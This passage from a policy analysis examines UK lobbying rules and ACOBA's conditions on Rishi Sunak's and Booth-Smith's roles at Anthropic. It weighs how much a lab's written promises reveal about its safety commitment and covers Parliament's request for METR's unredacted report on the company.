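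It also suggested raising the maximum fine for breaking the lobbying rules from £7,500 to £75,000. Even the higher figure is trivial for a company such as Anthropic, which The Next Web reports signed a $45 billion computing deal in August. A lab would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine. The registrar has issued only 31 penalty notices and has imposed the maximum fine once, according to Mortimer.

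The government has been slow to respond. *Beyond the Vote* (2026) reports that a minister told MPs the government would answer the Ethics and Integrity Commission's reports within about six weeks, which would have meant late August. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in the meantime. On 22 October, 15 weeks after the report came out, the commission's chair, Doug Chalmers, wrote in its *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that "momentum has slowed" on standards reform and that Burnham had the proposals on his desk. The government does not appear to have published a full response by early December.

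Governments have failed to act on such reports before. In *The Ethics & Integrity Commission, One Year On*, the commission's chief executive, Stu Sterling, notes that governments have still not acted on many of its predecessor's recommendations on lobbying. The wider register would also need a new law, but without legislation the Cabinet Office could still publish a list of serious breaches or give one body responsibility for coordination.

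### What a lab's written promise is worth

Anthropic agreed in writing to follow ACOBA's advice on both Sunak and Booth-Smith. It promised that other senior staff would deal with the UK government, and said it had introduced internal procedures to keep Sunak's role within the limits. In Booth-Smith's case, it had hired someone specifically to handle UK policy.

Almost any lab would make such a promise, because refusing would embarrass both the lab and the recruit. In the earlier invented example, suppose 95% of committed firms and 90% of uncommitted firms would sign. A signature would then raise the chance that a firm is committed to safety from 40% to only about 41%.

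The promise is at least specific enough that a breach could be identified. For example, Sunak would clearly have broken the conditions if he had phoned a minister about an Anthropic contract. The minister would have known about the call, and a leak would have embarrassed the company. The lab ties its hands a little, in Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's terms, by agreeing to a precise public limit.

But the public had little chance of finding out about a breach. ACOBA published its final version of the Sunak letter four days before the committee closed, and nobody appears to have published a check on whether he or Anthropic kept to the terms. There is no sign that they broke them. Anthropic could have made the promise stronger evidence by publishing a log of its contacts with the UK government, including the names of the staff involved, or by letting an outside auditor inspect its internal procedures.

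Anthropic's actions after July 2026 would also be more informative than its original agreement. Once the two-year limits expired, it was free to ask Sunak for advice on UK contracts. If it had publicly extended the limits, it would have given up useful advice when no rule required it to. Even then, outsiders would have learned mainly about its attitude to political influence.

The conditions concern lobbying and confidential information, so a lab could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model or refuse to cooperate with the government's testers. A week after Anthropic announced Clifford's job, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI, which Sunak had founded and Clifford had helped build.

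Parliament has since asked Anthropic for evidence that bears more directly on safety. Byrne's committee requested the unredacted version of METR's November report on the company. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused, citing the company's original reason for the redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Sharing it would be a bigger concession for Anthropic than agreeing to ACOBA's conditions was, and would give MPs something they could check.
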